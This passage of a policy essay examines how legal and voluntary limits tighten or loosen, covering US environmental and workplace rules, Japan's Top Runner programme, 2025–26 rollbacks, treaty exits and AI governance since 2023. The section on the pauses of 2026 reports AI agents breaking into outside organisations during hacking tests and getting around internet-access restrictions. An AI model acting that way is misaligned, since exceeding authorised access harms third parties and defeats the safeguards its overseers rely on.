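Judging limits by age alone exaggerates the problem of outdated standards. The 1975 limits for asbestos manufacturing hardly matter if few such factories remain, and in some industries treatment may not have improved much. Slaughterhouses are better evidence that limits have fallen behind technology. The cleanest plants had cut their nitrogen discharges to more than two-thirds below the industry average with equipment already on the market, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *61 Groups Demand that EPA Update Industry Water Pollution Technology Standards*, but the EPA had not updated the limits for slaughterhouses since at least 2004.

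A duty to update a limit does not guarantee that the limit will change. The EPA had such a duty, but it reviewed its limits and decided not to revise many of them, a decision that environmental groups challenged in court in 2023. The agency may also have lacked the facts it needed. *Water Pollution* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the EPA's reviews could benefit from more information on treatment technologies. The European system goes further than a duty to review, since it requires regulators to publish what the best plants achieve and to change permits by a set date. These stronger duties alone do not prove that European limits have fallen faster.

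### A fixed list from 1968

American limits on chemicals in workplace air were not tied to current practice. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 and briefly let it adopt existing standards without public hearings. In 1971 the agency adopted about 400 limits, most of which a professional body of industrial hygienists had recommended in 1968. The hygienists kept revising their list every year, but most of the legal limits did not change. OSHA recognises that many of them are outdated and inadequate.

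By 1989 OSHA had used its full procedure to issue only 24 standards for particular substances, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). At that rate it would have needed more than 300 years to cover the 428 substances it wanted to regulate, so it handled them all in one rule. The rule lowered 212 existing limits and added 164 new ones, according to *Court Decision Affecting PELs* (2012), a post on the unofficial blog OSHA Compliance Manual.

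In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. OSHA had sorted the substances into 18 groups by type of harm but had not quantified the risk from each substance, according to Quimbee's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Occupational Safety*. The court also found that OSHA had not shown the new limits were feasible. OSHA stopped enforcing them in March 1993 and then revoked them in *Air Contaminants* (1993), which restored the old values.

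OSHA had the power to update the limits and tried to, so this failure was not due to the lack of a responsible agency. The burden of proof was a bigger obstacle, because OSHA needed evidence on each substance to change the limits, even though it had adopted the first ones without hearings.

A legal reference to the hygienists' latest list would have avoided that problem, but industry has resisted such references. When another American rule defined hazardous chemicals partly by the "latest edition" of the list, the industry petitioners were most troubled by those words, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. A rule that refers to the list also adopts its weaknesses. Rappaport recounts in *Implications of OSHA's reliance on TLVs in developing the air contaminants standard* that a federal research institute presented data indicating that the hygienists' values gave too little protection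 for 98 substances.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan introduced energy-efficiency standards in 1980, but they achieved little because officials seldom revised them and mostly negotiated them with industry, according to *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*. The Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, left less room for negotiation. Officials identify the most efficient product on sale in each category and use it to set the standard for the whole industry. Manufacturers have three to ten years to meet that standard, according to a presentation published by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

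According to the IEA's *Top Runner Programme*, each manufacturer or importer has to meet the standard on average across its sales. If the standard is 100, a company that sells 600 televisions scoring 110 and 400 scoring 85 exactly meets it.

The programme makes a company's best product a future requirement for every company, including the one that made it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to hold back, as did the Soviet factory manager whose target rose whenever he exceeded it. *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano and Ohashi, 2018) tests whether television makers held back, using sales records for 854 models sold in Japan between April 2008 and March 2012. It concentrates on six companies that made 97 per cent of the sets sold. Officials had settled the standard by about February 2009 and enforced it from April 2012.

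If companies were holding back efficiency gains, their best new models should have improved abruptly once those models could no longer raise the standard. Efficiency did jump around February 2009 among full high-definition televisions, but not among lower-resolution ones.

A jump could have other causes, such as a new component, so the timing is only suggestive. Amano and Ohashi therefore built a model of the market, using prices and sales to estimate how much buyers valued efficiency and what each set cost to make. They inferred the cost of launching a set from the companies' choices, since a company that declined to launch one presumably expected to lose money on it. They then simulated what the companies would have sold if the companies had ignored how their products would affect the future standard. In the simulation, every company offered more efficient sets in the full high-definition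 categories.

The simulations also tested whether the leading companies would have gained from a stricter standard that burdened their rivals. Raising the standard by 10 per cent changed the average yearly profit of the most efficient companies as follows:

| Who must meet the stricter standard | Full high-definition category | Lower-resolution category |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | −$6.42 million | −$19.06 million |
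| Only the leading company | −$6.37 million | −$18.84 million |
| Only its rivals | −$0.015 million | −$0.195 million |

A leading company gained nothing even when only its rivals faced the stricter standard, because they responded by selling efficient sets at fairly low prices and took some of its customers. This counts against the prediction that firms ahead of their rivals will lobby for tighter limits, at least in industries where the rivals can catch up at similar cost. Competition did not stop companies from holding back, although it almost stopped this behavior in the laboratory experiments with employers and workers.

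These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that the cost of efficiency would have fallen at the same pace without the programme. The study also covers only one product, in a period when it was improving very quickly. On a scale where the standard is 100, the average new set scored 75 in 2008 and 140 in 2011. The standard was based on the best set of early 2009, so the average new set was well ahead of that set by 2011, before the standard took effect. The standard raised the average efficiency of sets sold by an estimated 5 points compared with a very loose standard, while new models were improving by about 22 points a year.

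The programme as a whole covered 23 product groups and improved their efficiency by 19 per cent by 2009, according to bigEE, which assumes that products met their targets. By 2010 the standards were cutting emissions by 21 million tonnes a year, according to Sitra's *Appliance efficiency*. But Amano and Ohashi warn that simply comparing efficiency before and after a standard can overstate its effect. If a company could already make a set scoring 120 but sold only sets scoring 100 until officials had chosen the standard, some of its later improvement would come from technology it already had. Households also bought larger refrigerators and more air conditioners, which offset some of the electricity saved.

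### Who decides what counts as best

A company that has to meet "the state of the art" may not know whether it is complying until an official or a judge decides. Published numbers remove that uncertainty but become outdated. Europe compromises by keeping the open-ended duty in the law and putting the numbers in documents with a review date, so that companies can plan several years ahead.

Established companies can also influence what officials regard as the best technique, because they know most about it. In Japan, an industry group supplied the data that the government used to set the television standard. A company with old equipment has an interest in arguing that a cleaner process is unproven, while a firm that sells the process has the opposite interest. The European Union's 2024 revision gives the sellers more influence by creating an innovation centre, assisted by technology providers,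 researchers and campaign groups. The Commission must take the centre's findings into account when it revises the reference documents.

A duty to match the best practice in an industry can permit too much risk when the whole industry's practice is poor. If the safest of ten companies has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, the duty permits that risk, even if the public would accept only a tenth of it. If that company then cuts its safety budget, the duty loosens without any vote. Young industries are especially prone to this problem, so it matters for AI rules that refer to the state of the art.

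European law limits the danger with requirements that do not depend on what industry does. If the best available techniques would still leave the local air or water below legal quality standards, officials must add further measures to the permit. Exemptions also cannot allow emissions above the fixed limits in the directive's annexes, where these apply. The strictest Kalkar standard is also based on what scientists consider necessary rather than on what companies already do, but it is of little use if scientists do not yet know which precautions would be enough.

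## Agreed limits that were loosened, postponed or abandoned

A duty to match the best current practice can loosen unnoticed if that practice gets worse. Governments usually loosen limits more openly, as they did in several ways in 2025 and 2026.

| Form of loosening | Case | What happened | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | US greenhouse gas limits for vehicles | The EPA repealed them and their legal basis in February 2026 | In effect during court challenges |
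| Delay | EU carbon dioxide target for cars in 2025 | In May 2025 the EU let carmakers average their results over 2025–2027 | In force |
| Exemption | EU zero-emission requirement for 2035 | In November 2026 a parliamentary committee voted to count cars that run only on approved fuels as zero-emission | Proposal |
| Non-enforcement | US fuel-economy standards | In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing them to zero | In force |
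| Withdrawal | Mine Ban Treaty | Five states bordering Russia left between December 2025 and February 2026 | Outside the treaty |
| Blocked next step | Shipping's net-zero framework | In October 2025 governments postponed adoption | Not adopted |

Opponents of a limit often loosen it in whatever way needs the fewest votes. Most American laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a budget law needs only a simple majority. Congress therefore used a budget law to cut the fine for missing fuel-economy standards to zero, and left the standards themselves in place.

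### American vehicle rules

The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the EPA issued its "endangerment finding", a formal decision that these gases threaten health and welfare. The finding became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. On 12 February 2026 the agency repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse gas limit for vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The EPA argued mainly that the Act does not authorise vehicle limits meant to address global climate change.

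Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states followed in March. By mid-August the federal appeals court in Washington had set no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that on 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while young plaintiffs pursued their challenge.

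Reason's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) is sympathetic to the agency's reading of the Clean Air Act but argues that the Supreme Court's 2007 judgment rules it out. *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen 2026) points out that all five justices in the 2007 majority have since left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain. If the Court now accepts the agency's argument, no future EPA could restore the limits without a new law. That would be a more serious loss than the repeal of a single standard, which the next administration could replace.

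The 2025 action against California's vehicle rules also depended on procedure. In February the EPA sent Congress three of the waivers that let the state set its own limits, and labelled them federal "rules". One covered a requirement that all new passenger vehicles sold in the state be zero-emission by 2035, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*. The label mattered because Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in each chamber, and the law then forbids the agency to reissue it in much the same form. Congress's audit office had advised that the waivers were not rules, but the Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the car waiver.

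President Trump signed the three resolutions in June 2025, and eleven states sued the same day. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge called the states' argument legally untested but saw "some irregularity" in what Congress had done, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. The case was still undecided in September.

In June 2026 the EPA tried to reclassify four more California waivers. On 2 September a federal court ordered it to restore the earlier position, but the order does not bind Congress, where resolutions against those waivers were pending (Mondaq, *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers*). The government has appealed (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

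### The European Union's 2035 target

In 2023 the EU agreed that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide, which would effectively end sales of petrol and diesel cars. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring a 90 per cent cut from the 2021 average instead. Carmakers would have to offset the remaining 10 per cent with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU or for renewable fuels, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling*.

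Parliament's Environment Committee went further on 4 November 2026, voting 48 to 30 for a cut of 87.5 per cent, with steel credits counting for up to another 7.5 points (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). Carmakers would not have to offset the last 5 points.

The share of petrol or hybrid cars a company can sell under these targets depends on how much those cars emit. Suppose a company sells electric cars and petrol cars, and each petrol car emits as much as the average new car of 2021. Leaving credits aside, a target of 90 per cent would let one in ten of its cars run on petrol, and 87.5 per cent would let one in eight. If the company replaced the petrol cars with hybrids that emitted half as much, it could sell twice as many hybrids as it had petrol cars.

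Several northern governments want to keep the 100 per cent target, while those of France, Germany and Italy want 90 per cent with no compulsory offset, according to Autotypos' *Τελικά τέλος οι θερμικοί κινητήρες το 2035;*. France and Germany agreed on this position in October, and in return Germany promised to support stricter requirements for European content in subsidised products, according to Newsbomb's *Ρήγμα στην ΕΕ για το 2035*. Ireland, which chaired the negotiations, hoped for a compromise on 11 December, and the full Parliament was due to vote that month. The 100 per cent target remains law until Parliament and the governments agree on a replacement.

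### Leaving a treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers had recommended withdrawal in March 2025 because they thought the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. The other four had never joined it.

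Both treaties require six months' notice, and a country that is at war when the notice expires stays bound until the war ends. The rule is meant to stop governments from abandoning the ban just when they want the weapons, but it also gives a threatened country a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

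The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. Its first withdrawal lasted less than four months because a new president rejoined. No other country left then, so a treaty can survive the departure of a very large member. However, the remaining members' annual climate conference ended without a pact in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

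### Shipping's postponed vote

The International Maritime Organization's net-zero framework would require ships to cut their greenhouse gas emissions in stages and charge those that emit too much. Members approved the draft in April 2025 but postponed formal adoption that October, after President Trump threatened sanctions against countries that voted for it.

The voting rules made delay much easier than adoption. Postponement needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, while adopting the framework would have required 71 of the same 106 votes.

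In April 2026 IMO members reopened the Net-Zero Framework to amendments. It came through talks in September largely intact, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. But a working group in November did not agree on a text, and several delegations argued that compulsory payments did not belong in the pollution treaty, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The IMO then reassigned 4 December, the day reserved for adoption, to further committee talks.

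*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 3 December observers expected the framework's rules to start in 2029 instead of 2027, and governments to renegotiate the reduction targets they had approved in 2025. The committee still had to approve its report the next day. No existing limit has become weaker, but shipowners who ordered cleaner ships because they expected the rules may have to wait years for the advantage they paid for.

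### What the loosened limits had in common

A list of loosened limits cannot show why they loosened, because limits that survived may have faced the same pressures.

Security explains the timing of the landmine withdrawals well, since all five countries border Russia and left within four years of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The greater threat made withdrawal more likely but not inevitable, as Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Norway may have had less military need for mines because its border with Russia is short and in the far north, and it may have been more attached to the ban because it had hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty.

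The idea that limits loosen when their costs fall heavily on one industry fits the European case, where carmakers pressed hard for relief, better than it fits the repeal of the American endangerment finding. According to Nilsen, the American Petroleum Institute had not fought to end the finding, partly because a patchwork of state laws might replace federal rules. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, thinks the industry would rather have a weak regulator than none. The shipping industry has a similar worry. Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026) reports that nine international shipping bodies asked governments for common global rules before the November talks. The postponement went ahead anyway.

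The United States did more damage to the shipping framework than to the Paris Agreement. The other Paris members could keep their pledges without American help. In shipping, the United States needed only to persuade enough governments to postpone a decision, and it could threaten to punish those that refused.

By contrast, the IMO kept its limit on sulphur in ships' fuel under pressure. The rule agreed in 2008 allowed the final cut to move from 2020 to 2025 if a review found too little clean fuel, but governments decided in 2016 to keep the earlier date. Two years later, a proposal to begin with an "experience-building phase" won too little support. American refiners that had invested in cleaner fuel campaigned against delay. The limit was also protected because opponents would have needed a two-thirds majority to amend it, the same rule that now obstructs the net-zero framework.

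Investment helps a limit tighten only if it also suits the next step. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* reports that some owners who spent heavily on ships powered by liquefied natural gas, a fossil fuel they regarded as transitional, have sided with the framework's opponents. They resemble the factories that bought filters under a weak cap and then had reason to resist the process that would replace the filters.

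### Clauses that forbid weaker limits

An anti-backsliding clause forbids replacing a limit with a weaker one. The best-known example, in American law on household appliances, has since 1987 barred the Department of Energy from amending a standard in a way that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient.

The main test of the clause concerned air conditioners. Their minimum efficiency rating was 10, and a higher rating means more cooling for the same electricity. In January 2001, as President Clinton left office, the department published a standard of 13 that would apply from 2006. The Bush administration replaced it with a standard of 12. For the same cooling, a machine rated 13 uses about 23 per cent less electricity than one rated 10, and one rated 12 uses about 17 per cent less.

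The department argued that a standard of 12 was still stricter than the one in force. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that the stricter standard of 13 became the minimum when it was published, even though manufacturers did not yet have to meet it. That standard took effect in January 2006. The clause therefore prevented a new administration from replacing the standard with a weaker one, even though it had already issued the weaker rule.

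The clause has been less effective against other ways of loosening standards. In 2020 the department created a separate class for dishwashers with a normal cycle of an hour or less, and set no efficiency standard for it. The next administration abolished the class, but in 2024 another appeals court found that the department had not justified doing so. Congress can also override the clause, as it can any ordinary law. In May 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled several recent standards, including one for tankless gas water heaters.

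California tried to get similar protection by contract. In 2023 large truck makers promised to follow the state's emission rules even if a court or Congress took away its authority to enforce them. After Congress cancelled the waivers, four of the companies sued to escape the agreement. The Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit on their side, arguing that California could not use the agreement to enforce rules it no longer had the power to impose.

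A clause that effectively prevents officials from loosening standards may also discourage them from setting strict ones. An official who knows that a rating of 13 can never return to 12 may choose 12 to be safe, much as participants in the Magdeburg experiment started low when they could not reduce their contributions later. The officials who set the 2001 standard did not react this way, but they were about to leave office and had a reason to bind their successors.

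### Whether easy exit allows deeper commitments

Some scholars would instead seek strict limits by making agreements easier to leave. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued that a right to withdraw can encourage states to accept deeper commitments, because it protects them if the agreement turns out badly.

Suppose a government values a weapons ban at 20 if its neighbour stays peaceful, but would lose 200 under the ban if the neighbour became hostile, which has a 10 per cent chance. Without an exit clause, the ban is worth 18 minus 20, or −2, so the government refuses to sign. If it can limit the loss to 50 by leaving on six months' notice, the ban is worth 18 minus 5, or 13, and it signs. The other members gain a party, but that party may leave just when the ban matters most.

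In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Allison Nau examined withdrawal clauses in a random sample of treaties and argued that governments fit the terms of exit to the problem they face. If so, comparing treaties cannot easily show whether easy exit leads to deeper obligations, because governments choose the exit terms and the obligations together. The Mine Ban Treaty imposes a complete prohibition but allows withdrawal on six months' notice. The Paris Agreement required governments to wait three years before giving a year's notice, yet it lets each of them set its own target. Easy exit is not enough to produce deep obligations, and a treaty that is slower to leave can still have shallow ones.

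Leaving a treaty can also be easier than replacing the weapons destroyed under it. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. Now that it has withdrawn, it has to buy or make new ones, so the treaty went on restricting its defences for a while after it stopped being binding. This delay is shorter for technologies that are cheap and quick to copy.

### When a limit deserves to be loosened

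Some limits turn out to be stricter than the danger warrants. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued strict containment rules for the research it funded. It began to relax them in 1978, as evidence grew that most of the work was less dangerous than the scientists had feared. An anti-backsliding clause would have kept the original rules in place and slowed the development of useful medicines for little gain in safety.

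The reversals of 2025 and 2026 rest on different grounds. The EPA relied mainly on an argument about its legal powers, and the governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty did not claim that mines had become less dangerous to civilians. European carmakers complained about costs and competition. Loosening a limit can also be justified if complying with it costs far more than governments expected, but showing this requires different evidence from showing that the harm was exaggerated.

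An absence of accidents does not show whether the danger was exaggerated, because the limit may have prevented them. Biologists therefore tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria under high containment. They found that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

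## How existing limits on AI have moved since 2023

Governments and companies began setting limits on advanced AI only around 2023, and most of these limits are pledges that no court can enforce. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Legislators have already amended it once, tightening some parts and loosening others.

### Two new bans and a long delay

The AI Act originally prohibited eight practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. The bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

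The first formal amendments to the European Union's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on using AI to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also postponed duties for "high-risk" AI, which require providers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

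| Provision | Original start | Start under the Omnibus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Tightening |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Loosening |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Loosening |
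| Duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |

The online legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls it misleading to say only that the EU delayed the AI Act, because the list of bans grew from eight to ten and no rule already in force was rolled back. The claim that no rule was rolled back is clearer for the bans than for the Act as a whole. Companies had been required to train their staff in AI literacy since February 2025, and the compromise text also changed the rules on AI literacy, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

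The Omnibus delayed the EU AI Act's first high-risk duties by 16 months, taking effect six days before they were due to start. The European Commission had argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay may be justified, but it will have lasting effects because, with an exception for public authorities, the duties cover a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Systems sold during the delay can therefore stay outside the rules for years, much as existing aircraft models stay outside ICAO's limits for new designs.

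Parliament and the member states added two new bans to the EU's AI Act after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, created large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children in the winter of 2025–26. The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change, but this review did not produce the bans, and the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act contained neither. The scandal resembles the focusing events that political scientists describe. It came when the proposal was already under discussion, so legislators could add the bans to a bill that governments mainly wanted for the sake of a delay. The bans became law only eight months after the Commission made its proposal.

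### The computing threshold

Only a new law can change the EU AI Act's list of bans, but the European Commission can by itself change the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, used to train the model. The developer of a model above it must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

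The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technical progress. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. This procedure resembles tacit acceptance in shipping. The Commission could use it to tighten the limit by lowering the threshold, which would bring in more models, or to loosen the limit by raising it.

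The threshold can also loosen in effect if nobody changes it. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A developer could then match a 2024 model that needed 10²⁵ operations with an eighth as many in 2027, and would escape the presumption. The largest developers would probably stay above the threshold, because they also use more computing power each year. The rule would therefore miss small, capable models more than the most advanced ones. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold individually, but it first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

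Other parts of the Act refer to the state of the art. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with methods that reflect it, so their duty should grow as testing improves. Developers of high-risk systems only have to take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. This wording seems closer to the Kalkar judgment's standard of what most practitioners accept than to its standard of what the most advanced practitioners can do.

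### What companies promised and then revised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to define which risks from their models would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own thresholds in a policy it can rewrite.

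In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy that pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The new version also introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about the company's risks but have less assurance about what it will do.

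Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both policies make one company's caution depend on its rivals. If two companies are level and each will pause only when it has a clear lead, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to stop together. Companies may be unwilling to promise anything without such a condition, because it protects a careful developer from losing ground to a careless one. But it restrains companies least when they are competing most closely. The judges in the 1973 case on car exhausts similarly worried that the slowest large manufacturer would set the limit.

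### The pauses of 2026

Companies' conduct in 2026 did not simply follow these weaker texts. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in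 internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The next month it reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, half a year after it had dropped its general pledge to pause. Companies can evidently do more than their policies require, as participants did in the laboratory groups with a binding minimum. But no law required these pauses, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

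The incidents also led to pledges about oversight. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide that it had broken one of its own limits. But they do not make those limits stricter, and the company still decides how to respond to what they find.

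It is unclear how much of this response was due to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also placed a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in its highest category of cyber risk on 1 September, and a US senator opened an inquiry that month. Any of these could have made OpenAI's managers more cautious.

### Voluntary agreements between governments and companies

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees on safety. The accord has no legal force, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. On paper, it still slightly tightens the limits on any signatory that had no outside auditor.

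Governments and seven companies supported another text on 9 November, at a meeting organised by President Macron of France. Libnanews (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Independent assessments should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. But the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

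Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. Many governments could also do little to apply such a framework. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites a UN official's estimate that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, compared with six in low-income countries.

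Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. The United States is likely to resist it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as saying in November that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for the technology.

These texts continue a series that began in November 2023 with *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that AI poses significant risks. By February 2026, 86 countries were willing to sign the declaration of a summit in New Delhi, but it too contained only voluntary measures, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. More countries have joined, but the commitments have not become much stronger. In November 2026,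 AI100, a Stanford University research project, concluded that such declarations had neither legal force nor any effect on norms, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. The claim about norms may be too strong, because several companies published their first safety policies after promising to do so in Seoul.

### Human control of military AI

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

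Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the two leaders had reached a broader understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| | 2024 statement | 2026 understanding, as Bessent described it |
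|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" in one sentence, "major" actions or operations in others |
| Role for people | Control | Involvement |
| Record | Written American and Chinese summaries | An American interview, with no written statement |
| Monitoring | None announced | None announced |

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers all major military operations, not only nuclear weapons. But it requires less of the people involved. As Villar argued about targeting, a person can approve a machine's choice without knowing enough to control it.

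The evidence that China agreed is also weaker than in 2024, when, according to Dawn, its official summary repeated the point about nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement therefore remains the firmer commitment, although it covers far less and is not legally binding either.

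### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in one resolution in August 2025. The panel's 40 members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and report every year. They may not recommend particular policies, and their mandate excludes military uses, so they cannot examine whether people really control AI weapons. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

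The panel's first findings were due at the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres told delegates there that the panel would provide the evidence and the Dialogue must provide direction. The Montreal Protocol's panels also only advise, but governments can use their reports to tighten a binding schedule. The AI panel reports to a discussion forum that has no limit to adjust.

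### How far three years of evidence can go

The EU's AI Act is the only major binding law in the record that bans AI practices. Legislators have amended it once, adding to its list of bans within about two years of adoption. A first list of AI prohibitions can therefore grow, but one amendment is not enough to show how often such lists will grow or whether the next change will depend on another scandal. There is also little evidence about compliance, because the new bans have only just begun to apply.

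Voluntary limits have changed more often than binding ones, probably because they are easier to change. A company can rewrite a policy in a few weeks, and it can pause or resume training without rewriting it. Three years of pledges are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to incidents and competition than of whether an international prohibition would tighten.

The delayed European duties are due to start in December 2027, which will provide a clearer test. If they start then, the delay will have been a temporary loosening, like those carmakers obtained in the 1970s. If legislators postpone them again, companies will have less reason to prepare for any later date.

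## Design features that could let international AI red lines tighten

Because international limits on AI have such a short record, treaty designers have to borrow procedures from older treaties, and not all of them will transfer. Governments tightened the ozone limits by lowering the number of tonnes allowed, but many AI red lines forbid behaviour that has no comparable quantity to lower. For example, a ban on autonomous self-replication would forbid building an AI system that can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human approval.

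### Turning behaviour into a number

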